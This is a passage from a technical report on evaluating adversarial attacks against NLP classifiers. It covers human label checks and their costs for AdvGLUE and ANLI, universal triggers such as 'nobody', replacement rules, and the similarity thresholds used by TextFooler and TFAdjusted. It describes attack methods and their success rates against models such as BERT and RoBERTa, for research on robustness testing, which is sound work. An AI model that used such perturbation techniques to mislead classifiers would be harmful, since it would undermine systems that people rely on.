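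Before the human filter, kappa was 0.26 on the altered SST-2 texts and 0.74 on unaltered ones. For MNLI, the figures were 0.33 and 0.62. The attacks therefore produced many texts whose labels readers couldn't agree on, besides any whose label had clearly changed.

After the filter, kappa rose to 0.52 for SST-2 and 0.67 for MNLI. This is weak evidence of quality, because removing the texts people disagree about automatically raises kappa. In the example above, dropping the two reviews with three-to-two splits raises kappa from 0.6 to 0.8 (if the labels stay balanced), even though no votes have changed. The filter also raises the human accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the finished SST-2 set, 87%. They compare one randomly chosen vote with the majority, and after the filter at least four of the five votes match the majority, so the expected score can't be lower than 80%. At 87%,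 probably only about a third of the examples were unanimous.

A more informative check is to show the finished set to new annotators who took no part in the filtering.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

According to the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Automatic filters removed most of the discarded examples, as shown in an appendix table that breaks the removals down by stage for 100 successful examples per task, averaged over five word-level attacks. The 90% figure, which Cao and colleagues repeat, can therefore be misread as the share of examples that people rejected.

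| What happened to the example | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool all three models | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| Too many changed words | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 |

No annotator voted on 77.5 of the 100 sentiment examples. Annotators saw about 22.4, of which they rejected 12.0 (53%) and kept 10.4. For MNLI, they saw 19.2 and rejected 13.6 (71%). These rates are still high, but about two-thirds of the human rejections happened because annotators disagreed with each other, not because they agreed on a new label.

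An example that fails the transfer filter can still be valid. If an alteration fools BERT but not RoBERTa and the gold label still holds, BERT has made a real error. The fidelity filter doesn't test the label either, since a long review can keep its label after many replacements.

The share of all 100 examples that were valid is therefore unknown. The rejection rate among the examples people saw is not a reliable estimate, because the filters had already changed the proportion of valid examples. The transfer filter probably lowered that proportion, since competent models all predict the new label when an edit really changes the correct one. The word limit may have raised it by removing the most heavily edited texts.

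The same caution applies to the attack success rates after filtering. TextFooler's rate on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, but 9.0% isn't its rate of confirmed failures against any one model. Annotators kept 37% of the TextFooler examples they saw. If the automatically removed examples had passed annotation at the same rate, the confirmed rate would be about 35%.

### The price of a kept example

The annotators' pay for one kept example is:

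cost per kept example = votes per example × pay per vote ÷ share kept

Wang and colleagues report paying $0.40 per batch for SST-2 and $1.00 for MNLI in the training phase, and twice as much in the main phase. Training batches held 20 examples and main batches held ten, so "twice as much" could mean per batch or per example.

If pay doubled per batch, an SST-2 worker earned $0.80 for ten examples, or 8 cents per vote. Five votes cost $0.40. Annotators kept 46.5% of the examples, so each kept example cost $0.40 / 0.465 = $0.86. If pay doubled per example, it rose from 2 to 4 cents per vote, and every cost is halved. The table gives the costs under both readings for all five tasks. RTE is another inference task, QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

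| Task | Share kept by annotators | Cost per judged example | Cost per kept example | Kept, if pay doubled per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 47% | $0.40 | $0.86 | $0.43 |
| QQP | 32% | $0.50 | $1.54 | $0.77 |
| RTE | 42% | $1.00 | $2.37 | $1.18 |
| QNLI | 30% | $1.00 | $3.32 | $1.66 |
| MNLI | 29% | $1.00 | $3.41 | $1.71 |

An MNLI example costs four times as much as an SST-2 example, partly because annotators earn two and a half times as much per vote and fewer examples pass the check.

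These figures leave out the crowdsourcing platform's fees, the researchers' time, the computing cost of the attacks and the cost of training workers, including those who failed the test. If all 100 workers were paid for one training batch, training cost $40 for SST-2 and $100 for MNLI. Spread over the several hundred word-level examples kept for each task, that adds about 5 cents per SST-2 example and 11 cents per MNLI example.

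The choice of attack can matter as much as the task. The next table uses the higher pay estimate. CompAttack is a white-box attack that combines typos, synonyms and words that fit the context.

| Attack | SST-2 share kept | SST-2 cost | MNLI share kept | MNLI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 78% | $0.51 | 65% | $1.53 |
| CompAttack | 50% | $0.79 | 17% | $5.89 |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | $0.83 | 20% | $5.03 |
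| TextFooler | 37% | $1.08 | 22% | $4.45 |
| Particle swarm | 35% | $1.14 | 23% | $4.37 |

TextBugger is the cheapest attack on both tasks, probably because readers can usually work out a misspelled word. On MNLI, annotators kept fewer than a quarter of the examples from each of the other attacks, so an attack that needs few queries can still be expensive. For example, BERT-Attack uses fewer queries than TextFooler, but the MNLI examples annotators kept from it cost slightly more.

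Collecting five votes on each of 100 raw sentiment examples would cost $40. The automatic filters leave only about 22 for people to read, which cuts the cost to about $9. This filtering makes sense for a shared benchmark, which needs examples that are hard for many models. Someone testing a single model should leave out the transfer filter, because it would throw away valid evidence against that model.

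Stopping the vote on an example once its result is settled reduces the number of votes needed without changing any decision. Under the four-of-five rule, an example fails as soon as two people vote against the original label and passes as soon as four vote for it. With the reader accuracy assumed earlier, stopping at that point takes an average of 4.3 votes for a valid sentiment example, 3.5 for a muddled one and 2.2 for a reversed one, instead of five. The saving is greatest for attacks that produce many label errors.

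### Adversarial examples written by people

Researchers can also pay people to write the examples instead of generating them with a program, but these examples need checking too. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the best-known dataset of this kind, ANLI, in *Adversarial NLI*. A crowd worker received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model answered immediately. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

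Nie and colleagues had two other workers label the pair whenever the model's answer differed from the target label. If both agreed with the writer, the example passed. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. If the verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the example went into the training data only. Nie and colleagues discarded examples with no agreement. They didn't verify examples that the model got right, so they used those only for training too.

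The data collection had three rounds, each against a stronger model or group of models. "Claimed" errors are the share of all hypotheses on which the model disagreed with the writer, and "confirmed" errors are the share that also passed verification.

| Round | Claimed errors | Confirmed errors | Share of claims confirmed | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 199 seconds |
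| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 284 seconds |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% | 283 seconds |

Examples written by people still need a label check, since checkers confirmed only about half of the writers' apparent successes. The confirmed share also fell after the first round, as expected when the model improves but people make label mistakes at the same rate. Round 3 is harder to compare with earlier rounds because it added news, fiction and other new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed share fell again, to 47%, and the time per confirmed error was 337 seconds.

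*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) also shows why it is important to count only apparent successes. Extra workers checked every hypothesis, whether or not it had fooled the model. The researchers discarded adversarial hypotheses for low agreement only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

A linguist who reviewed 500 verified ANLI examples from each round still marked 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. In one verified example, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, and the model chose entailment. As in the earlier example about rooms with balconies, the answer depends on whether "some" implies "not all". The example counts as a confirmed model failure, though the model's answer is defensible.

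*Dynabench* (2021) gives dollar figures that the datasets' creators supplied privately. Creating and validating an example cost about $0.50 for the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. It isn't clear whether the ANLI average covers every example or only the verified ones. If it covers every example, a confirmed error cost about $10.50, because only 9.5% of the hypotheses were confirmed errors. That reading is unlikely, because writers averaged 5.7 attempts in 283 seconds, and a dollar per attempt would come to more than $70 an hour, a very high rate for crowd work even with verification included. A confirmed error therefore probably cost much closer to $1.00.

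If so, creating and checking an ANLI example cost less than checking a machine-made MNLI example for AdvGLUE, at either estimate of AdvGLUE's pay. This is partly because ANLI needed only two or three votes per claimed error and confirmed half of the claims, or four to six votes per confirmed error, while AdvGLUE needed about 17 per kept MNLI example. But ANLI can't measure how often a small change turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because its hypotheses are new sentences, not alterations of existing ones.

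Human-written examples also become expensive when the model is strong. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, asked crowd workers to write reading-comprehension questions and offered a bonus for each valid one that the model answered incorrectly. Three other workers checked each question. Only 1.86% of the questions were validated errors, and each validated error took 4,863 seconds (81 minutes). At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, each would cost about $20. An earlier study of an older model reported a rate of 8.8%. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the drop to a more robust model and stricter checking.

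They also tried giving the writers machine-generated questions to edit. Among the versions with no bonus for fooling the model, the most efficient one offered writers the questions the model had answered worst. It raised the rate of validated errors to 4.02% and cut the time per error to 1,760 seconds (about 29 minutes). A person still approved or rewrote every question, and other people checked it.

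### Estimating the cost of a new check

These dollar figures date from 2021 or earlier, so the number of votes is a better starting point for a new budget. At AdvGLUE's rejection rates, each kept example takes about 10.8 votes for SST-2 and 17.1 for MNLI. Multiplying those numbers by the current price of a vote gives a first estimate of the cost per kept example.

If a crowd worker earns $15 an hour and needs 30 seconds per vote, a vote costs 12.5 cents, and a kept example costs $1.34 for SST-2 and $2.13 for MNLI. If the texts are contracts or medical notes, and an expert who earns $100 an hour needs three minutes for each, a vote costs $5, and a kept example costs about $85, assuming the same rejection rate as for MNLI. Using three experts instead of five would lower that to about $51 if the share of examples kept stayed the same. These wages and times are only illustrations, but they show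 why the cost of checking can determine which attack is practical for an expert task.

Some tasks need trained readers even when the texts are short. For hate speech, the Dynabench project hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, because the meaning of a post can depend on the speaker and the context. Training and supervising analysts adds to the cost of each vote.

The rejection rate also needs updating, because AdvGLUE's examples came from attacks on BERT and RoBERTa. In the earlier comparison of four classifiers, people had to judge 1.5 examples per confirmed failure for the weakest classifier and 6.3 for the strongest. With five votes per example at 20 cents each, a confirmed failure costs about $1.50 for the weakest and $6.30 for the strongest.

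A pilot of 100 examples is usually enough for a rough budget. At five votes per example and 20 cents per vote, the pilot costs $100. If annotators keep 30 of the 100, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%, so 1,000 kept examples would cost about $2,500 to $4,800.

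## Checking a shared perturbation once instead of every example

Most of that cost comes from reading every altered text separately. A universal perturbation is the same in every text, so people might be able to approve it once and skip the individual checks. Skipping them is safe only if the added text can't change the correct answer for any input. Whether it can depends on both the added text and the task.

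### Text that should not affect the answer

Wang and colleagues relied on this reasoning for part of AdvGLUE. They took two kinds of distracting text from existing test suites: randomly generated web addresses or user names, and statements that are always true, such as "and true is true" or "and false is not true". In inference tasks, they added these statements to the end of the hypothesis. They treated the examples with either kind of text as valid by definition and didn't send them to annotators. These examples make up 1,013 of the 4,978 test items, so at five votes each this saved about 5,000 votes.

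The argument is strongest for the true statements. Adding an always-true statement to a hypothesis with "and" leaves the hypothesis true in exactly the same situations, so its relation to the premise can't change. A random web address makes no claim, so it shouldn't change the sentiment of a review.

Whether added text preserves the label still depends on the task. Wang and colleagues did not add distracting text to QQP, the question-comparison task, because it might affect the answer. For example, if only one of two identical questions ends with a link, a reader may think they have different meanings.

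Skipping the check also keeps items with doubtful original labels, like those found when annotators labeled unaltered MNLI items. The five-vote check removes many such items from the rest of AdvGLUE.

A more recent paper, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), did check its added text. It covers attacks on models that solve arithmetic word problems without writing out their steps. The attacks put a short prefix, such as three tokens, in front of a problem. The researchers used another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to judge whether each prefix could change the answer to its problem. The highest share of prefixes judged able to do so, for any model and dataset, was 2.04%, or one in 49. The samples were small, and even 0 in 49 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. Qwen3.5-4B judged each prefix together with its own problem, so the low rates are evidence about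 irrelevant added text whether or not an attacker reuses it.

### When the added text makes a claim

A trigger search looks for text that changes the model's output, and meaningful words often do that effectively. Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words, but such a list can't cover every meaningful word. Song and colleagues used the same kind of list, and one of their triggers for negative reviews was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". The phrase is garbled, but "deliver" and "deeply affected" sound like a critic's praise. Another of their triggers, "combined energy efficiency", expresses no opinion about a film and still lowered accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. Someone checking labels could approve the second trigger quickly but would want to read the first in several reviews.

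Natural language inference is more sensitive, because any new claim in the hypothesis can change the label. If readers treat the trigger as an extra statement joined to the hypothesis by "and", the correct label follows from logic.

| Original label | Trigger follows from the premise or is always true | Premise leaves the trigger open | Trigger contradicts the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
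| Neutral | Neutral | Usually neutral | Contradiction |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

"And true is true" belongs in the first column, so it is safe for all three labels. But Song and colleagues' trigger for entailment pairs, "some black women taking the photo last month", reduced the classifier's accuracy on those pairs to 0%. That is poor evidence of a flaw if readers treat the phrase as part of the hypothesis, because few premises mention a photo taken last month and "entailment" is therefore no longer the correct label for most pairs.

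Contradiction is the only label that stays correct in every column. This may be another reason triggers worked so poorly on contradiction pairs, since a model that takes the added claim into account should still predict contradiction.

Some tasks need an expert reviewer. Xu and colleagues inserted "may vote against" into unfair terms of service, producing phrases like "a may vote against non-material breach", and the classifier's prediction switched from unfair to fair. Their human study tested whether people could find the altered sentence, so it doesn't show whether the clause was still unfair. "May vote against" looks like an editing mistake, but another trigger contains "shall testify unless", and in a contract such words can create or limit an obligation. They also inserted triggers at the beginning, middle and end, and a phrase that is harmless at the end of a clause might change its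 meaning in the middle.

### Two readings of "nobody"

Accuracy was near zero on entailment pairs with "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, and researchers disagree about whether this was a model failure. In the earlier example of two dogs running through a field, the altered hypothesis would be "nobody there are animals outdoors".

Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to a shortcut learned from the training data. On this reading, "nobody" is a stray word with no grammatical connection to the rest of the hypothesis. The rest still follows from the premise, so a model that answers "contradiction" is wrong. Words that negate nothing worked about as well, which supports this reading. "Championship" lowered the accuracy of one model, DA, on entailment pairs to 0.06%, and "sad" lowered it to 0.50%.

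The opposing view is that "nobody" negates the hypothesis, so "contradiction" is the correct answer. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) make this argument about inference triggers in general in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*. They attacked a RoBERTa-based fact checker that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They searched for the three best triggers for each of the six possible label changes, and 8 of the 18 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". They argue that putting "none" before a supported claim turns it into a refuted one.

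They then added a second goal to the search. A similarity model compared the claim with and without the trigger, and the search minimised a weighted sum:

0.6 × (loss against the target label) + 0.4 × (loss against the highest similarity score)

Without the similarity term, the ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" lowered the fact checker's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. With it, F1 fell only to 0.702. This suggests that changed meaning caused much of the original drop, though the term may also have rejected triggers that would have worked without changing the meaning. It also let some doubtful triggers through. "Never" was still among the best and lowered F1 to 0.048. Another was "always", which can make a claim too strong for the evidence to support.

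Neither group reports asking people to label inputs with the trigger in front, which would settle the question directly, but their results allow a partial test. If "nobody" acts as a plain negation, an entailed hypothesis becomes a contradiction, but a neutral one stays neutral. For example, if a premise doesn't establish whether some puppies are chasing a stick, it also doesn't establish whether no puppies are. A model that handles the negation correctly should therefore change its answer on entailment pairs but not on neutral ones.

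| Model and measure | Entailed or supported, without → with "nobody" | Neutral or insufficient evidence, without → with "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM, accuracy | 89.49% → 0.03% | 84.62% → 0.53% |
| RoBERTa fact checker, F1 | 0.938 → 0.036 | 0.817 → 0.678 |

ESIM, one of the 2019 inference models, fails on both kinds of input, which fits the shortcut explanation. Most of its errors on neutral pairs should count as failures under either reading. There are exceptions, because a reader might let "nobody" replace the subject. If the premise is "a man is eating" and the hypothesis is "a tall man is eating", the hypothesis then becomes "nobody is eating", which contradicts the premise.

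The fact checker behaves more like a model that handles negation correctly, so Atanasova and colleagues' explanation fits it better, though not perfectly. Negating a refuted claim should often produce a supported one, but none of the three best triggers for that change was a negation.

Nearly all of ESIM's new errors on the entailment pairs are confirmed failures if "nobody" is a stray word, but almost none are if it is a negation. A wrong decision about a trigger affects every example that contains it, whereas a wrong decision about a synonym in one review affects only that example.

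The right decision can also differ between inputs. For example, "nobody" forms an ordinary negation in "nobody sleeping on a bench" but not in "nobody the man is sleeping". Reviewers therefore need to see a trigger in a range of real inputs before approving it.

Making a shared trigger more readable can make it necessary to check every example. Atanasova and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write new, fluent claims containing their trigger words. Each claim was a different text with its own label, so annotators had to label all 312. Although an inference model had already screened the claims, the intended labels matched the annotators' poorly, with an F1 of 0.607 for triggers found with the similarity term and 0.566 for the others.

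### Approving a replacement rule

Another option is to have people approve a replacement rule, which a program then applies wherever it fits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, find such rules in five steps, using only the model's outputs:

1. **Paraphrase the inputs.** Translation models turn each sentence into Portuguese or French and back. The method keeps paraphrases that change a correct answer.
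2. **Turn the changes into rules.** If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", one possible rule is "What → Which". A narrower one is "What + noun → Which + noun".
3. **Filter the rules.** An automatic score must accept at least 90% of a rule's results as equivalent to the originals. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. **Choose a short list.** The program favours rules that change many answers and drops those that only repeat the effect of another rule.
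5. **Ask people.** They accept or reject each remaining rule.

The score in the third step compares two probabilities from the translation models:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Here x is the original sentence and x′ is the new one. The numerator is the probability of getting x′ when paraphrasing x, and the denominator is the probability of getting x back unchanged. Dividing by the denominator makes scores comparable between sentences, because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them and each one gets less.

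Some of the resulting rules are very simple. One of them, doubling the question mark at the end of a question, made a reading-comprehension model get 202 questions wrong, 3% of those it had answered correctly. Checking those questions separately, at five votes each, would take 1,010 votes, while a reviewer can approve the rule once.

The human study involved 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They first wrote up to ten rules of their own and saw immediately how many errors each rule caused. They then judged 20 automatic rules per task. To keep the comparison fair, the error figures included only the first ten automatic rules that each person accepted.

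| | Questions about images | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers changed by accepted automatic rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Time spent writing rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Time spent judging automatic rules | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Automatic rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

Judging a rule took about 30 seconds for image questions and 16 seconds for sentiment. The accepted rules caused three to five times as many errors as the rules people wrote.

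The review was necessary because people rejected more than half of the rules for image questions. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". This doesn't change the correct answer to "What is on the background?", but it turns "What is on?" into "What is in?", which may have a different correct answer.

An approved rule can still produce some invalid examples. The automatic filter allows up to 10% of a rule's results to change the meaning, while the printed rules each changed only about 1% to 4% of correct answers. In the worst case, every changed answer could come from an example whose meaning also changed. Reading the changed cases is therefore worthwhile when a rule changes few answers.

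Each approval also applies to only one task. Replacing "is" with "was" changed 4% of sentiment predictions, and those are real errors because tense doesn't affect whether a review is positive. In fact-checking, the same replacement could make a true claim false.

### How many examples to sample

Reviewers can test an approved trigger or rule on a random sample. Suppose a test adds one trigger to 10,000 inputs. With five votes each, a full check takes 50,000 judgements, while a sample of 300 takes 1,500. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of n texts contains no wrong labels is:

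(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So if reviewers find no failures in 300 texts, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Texts needed, with no failures | Judgements at five votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 295 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 1,495 |
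| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 14,975 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the test set, so a sample of 299 would also be enough for a million inputs. Failures in the sample raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.6% for one failure in 300, 2.6% for three and 5.6% for ten.

Readers make mistakes, so a sample with no rejected texts is unlikely. With the reader accuracy assumed earlier for sentiment, the four-of-five rule rejects about 9% of texts whose label is still correct, or 28 in a sample of 300. Someone has to reread the rejected texts next to their originals and decide whether the trigger caused the problem.

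The choice of texts to sample also matters. A failure rate below 1% among all 10,000 altered texts still allows almost 100 wrong labels. These make little difference if the trigger changed 7,000 answers, but if a replacement rule changed only 200, they could account for about half of the apparent successes. An estimate of confirmed failures should therefore use a sample of the apparent successes.

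Sampling reduces the number of judgements just as well for input-specific attacks, so the reduction doesn't depend on a shared perturbation. Suppose TextFooler has 7,000 apparent successes, and reviewers reject 90 of a random 300. Then about 30% of the apparent successes are invalid, with a margin of error of five percentage points, and roughly 4,900 are valid. This estimate takes 1,500 judgements, the same as before.

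### Removing bad examples together

A shared perturbation does help when the aim is to remove invalid examples. After the TextFooler check, reviewers can delete the 90 invalid examples they found, but about 30% of the 6,700 unread ones are also invalid. Reviewers would have to read all 6,700 to find them.

With triggers, reviewers can group failures by trigger and by gold label. Suppose a test uses five triggers on 2,000 inputs each, and reviewers sample 60 texts per trigger. They find 45 failures for "nobody" and none for the other four triggers. Removing all the "nobody" examples leaves 8,000, and because the 240 texts sampled from these had no failures, the failure rate among them is below about 1.2%. If all 45 failures came from entailment pairs, the neutral pairs with "nobody" might be worth keeping after reviewers check a larger sample of them.

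Developers can also fix errors that share a cause together. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted to the training data and retrained both models. They then applied the same rules to inputs that the models had originally got right. The error rate on these altered inputs fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

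## Keeping labels intact with automatic constraints

Sampling and approved rules reduce the number of texts people have to read, but people still have to read some. Most attacks rely on automatic constraints to avoid human reading. Morris and colleagues sort these constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an alteration of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

| Constraint | Requirement | Alteration that breaks it |
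|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day", with "compare" also garbled |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an edit | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Only the semantics constraint checks meaning. The "winter's day" version is grammatical, changes few characters and looks natural, so it could pass the other three. Those three can also reject text whose label is still correct, such as a clearly negative review full of typos.

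### Why similarity scores accept opposites

Attacks usually enforce the semantics constraint with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most word embeddings derive these numbers from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Suppose a tiny embedding counts how often each word occurs near three others.

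| | Near "film" | Near "acting" | Near "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| bad | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| superb | 5 | 8 | 0 |

cos(good, bad) = (8×7 + 6×6 + 7×8) / (√149 × √149) = 0.99

cos(good, superb) = (8×5 + 6×8 + 7×0) / (√149 × √89) = 0.76

A threshold of 0.9 would accept "bad" as a replacement for "good" and reject "superb". Raising the threshold doesn't help, because "bad" has a higher score than "superb".

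Real embeddings have the same problem. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east" in GloVe, and that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the five nearest to "expensive". TextFooler and the genetic attack both use their remedy, counter-fitting, which adjusts an existing embedding with lists of synonyms and antonyms. With distance d defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, it moves the words to reduce the sum of three penalties:

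- max(0, 1 − d) for each listed pair of antonyms
- d for each listed pair of synonyms
- any increase in distance between words that were close neighbours originally

In the toy embedding, the antonyms "good" and "bad" have a penalty of 0.99, and the synonyms "good" and "superb" have a penalty of 0.24. Counter-fitting therefore moves the antonyms apart and the synonyms closer together. In the real embedding, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" after counter-fitting were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

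The lists covered 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Counter-fitting also corrected some pairs that weren't on the lists, but "bride" and "groom" still had vectors that were too similar, as did "breakfast" and "dinner". Swapping two words from the same category can make an inference label wrong. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a paper on Turkish vocabulary, describes the same weakness in current embeddings. It trains a classifier to sort word pairs into synonyms, antonyms and words from the same category, without hand-made constraint lists. An attack could use such a classifier as a filter, but the classifier's mistakes would let wrong labels through.

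Sentence similarity has another weakness, which is that one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while most of the sentence stays the same. A simple encoder that averages word vectors shows the effect. If a sentence has n words, all the vectors have length 1, and different words in the sentence are perpendicular, replacing one word gives:

sentence similarity = (n − 1 + s) / n

Here s is the similarity between the old word and the new one. In a 20-word review, changing "good" to "bad" gives a sentence similarity of 0.9995 with the toy embedding. Even if counter-fitting had lowered s to 0, the sentence similarity would be 0.95. TextFooler's sentence filter requires about 0.88, so it would accept the change in both cases.

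Real encoders also take context into account, so they don't follow this formula exactly. Jin and colleagues found TextFooler's encoder less sensitive on short texts, the opposite of what averaging predicts. But a high score from a real encoder doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, yet the workers recruited by Hauser and colleagues approved even fewer of BAE's replacements than of BERT-Attack's.

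### Tightening the thresholds to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested how well two attacks met their own constraints. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten crowd workers per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

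The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers correctly told real film-review sentences from TextFooler's altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, with the same search method. They set its thresholds in two steps:

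1. **Words.** Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From their answers, the researchers chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They give TextFooler's own minimum as 0.5, although its original paper describes 0.7.
2. **Sentences.** With the word threshold fixed, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 examples per threshold, and on average they agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98.

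The sentence threshold applies to a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.88 that TextFooler uses with a different encoder. At 6 cents per rating, the 5,000 sentence ratings would have cost $300. That is cheap for a threshold that an attack can reuse, but the workers often disagreed. At 0.98, an average of only 5.6 out of ten workers chose the most common answer.

TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool detects. The table compares the two versions on BERT classifiers and shows the effect of removing one constraint from TFAdjusted. MR is a set of film-review sentences.

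| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
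| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Attack success fell from at least 85% to below 15% on every dataset. The word threshold mattered most, and the grammar checker hardly mattered. Workers also found the altered text harder to spot, correctly telling real sentences from altered ones 58.8% of the time. Nobody rated the inference examples, so the thresholds are untested on the task where a near-synonym is most likely to change the label.

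The search method mattered much less than the constraints, as in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic search raised the attack success rate from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict constraints and from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose ones.

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, and that much of the attack's success depends on this. If three successive versions each have a similarity of 0.95 to the one before, the similarity of the third to the original can be as low as 0.58. They changed the filter to compare every version with the original, then tried stricter thresholds.

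| Version of TextFooler | AG News success | Yelp success |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence filter | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Filter compares with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Filter compares with the original, same thresholds | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Word threshold 0.7, sentence threshold 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word threshold 0.8, sentence threshold 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence filter had almost no effect as TextFooler originally used it. Making the filter compare the altered text with the original lowered the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp.

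### What strict constraints miss

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about BERT, but they object to thresholds as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 because workers also approved some replacements with lower scores. A threshold set at the score where the average rating is acceptable also rejects the valid examples below it.

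Strict thresholds may therefore make a model look more robust than it is. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR sentences. In the harshest label check described earlier, readers confirmed only 41% of TextFooler's labels on IMDB. At that rate, about 35% of the attacks on MR would produce confirmed failures, over three times TFAdjusted's 10.6%. This is a rough comparison across different texts and classifiers, but it suggests that TFAdjusted rejects many attacks that cause real errors. TFAdjusted also requires the meaning to stay the same, which is stricter than requiring the sentiment label to stay correct.

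Attacks with looser constraints find more of these errors but give annotators more examples to check. The table below applies the MR success rates to 1,000 attacked inputs, with five votes per apparent success. The shares of valid examples are assumptions.

| | Loose constraints | Strict constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent successes | 866 | 106 |
| Share valid (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Confirmed failures | 520 | 95 |
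| Votes needed | 4,330 | 530 |
| Votes per confirmed failure | 8.3 | 5.6 |

Under these assumptions, strict constraints need about a third fewer votes per confirmed failure but miss more than 400 failures. If nobody checks the labels, the measured failure rate is 10.6% for the strict attack and 86.6% for the loose one, compared with confirmed rates of 9.5% and 52%. The strict attack's measured rate is closer to its confirmed rate, but it badly understates how many errors exist.

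Limits on the number of changed words have similar drawbacks. In one example published by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". This replaces one word in eight, or 12.5%, so it would pass the 15% limit that Wang and colleagues used for AdvGLUE, even though it removes much of the criticism. The limit also rejects heavily edited reviews whose labels are still correct.

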